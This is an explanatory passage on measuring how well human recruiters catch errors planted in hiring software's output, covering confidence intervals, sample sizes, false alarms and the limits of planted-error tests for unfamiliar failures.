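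Suppose a regulator has an auditor plant 100 errors in the hiring software's output, and the recruiters catch 60. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors they catch is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 50% to 70%. The table shows how the interval's width changes with the number of planted errors.

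| Planted errors | Caught | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many errors. A legal minimum would therefore have to specify the strength of the evidence as well as the catch rate. If the minimum were 60%, these recruiters would just pass on their measured rate, but they would need to catch about 70 of the 100 errors if the whole interval had to lie above 60%.

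The calculation also treats the planted errors as independent. If all 100 are versions of the same mistake, or one recruiter reviews most of them, the uncertainty about the recruiters as a group is greater than the interval indicates.

A realistic test takes time. If real errors occur once in 1,000 decisions and the auditor keeps planted errors equally rare, the recruiters must review about 100,000 decisions to see 100 planted errors. At one decision a minute, that takes almost 1,700 hours. A large employer could spread the work over many recruiters, but a small one would probably have to plant errors more often, which tends to raise the share that recruiters catch.

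A regulator would also need to limit false alarms, because recruiters who reverse every rejection would catch every wrong one. For critical events, an error should count as caught only if the overseer stops it before it causes harm. Companies should not choose the planted errors themselves, since they would have an incentive to choose obvious ones. The right minimum would depend on the possible harm and the other safeguards, so a single figure for all high-risk systems would make little sense.

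### What planted errors cannot show

The interval from 50% to 70% applies only to errors like the planted ones. An auditor can plant a misread qualification or a duplicated application, but not a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. A larger sample narrows the interval but does not remove this limitation.

Suppose recruiters' true catch rate for familiar errors is 60%, and a fifth of real errors are of a new kind. Their overall catch rate is then 48% if they catch none of the new errors and 68% if they catch all of them. The test doesn't measure how likely they are to catch a new kind of error. Recruiters who score well may be attentive people who would also notice unfamiliar errors, or they may have learned what planted errors look like.

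Auditors could reduce this uncertainty by asking outsiders to invent unfamiliar errors, keeping those errors secret, and reporting the results separately from those for familiar errors. If recruiters caught 60% of the familiar errors but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, the employer would know not to rely on the recruiters outside routine cases. Similar results on both would be encouraging, although the test could only include errors that someone had thought of.
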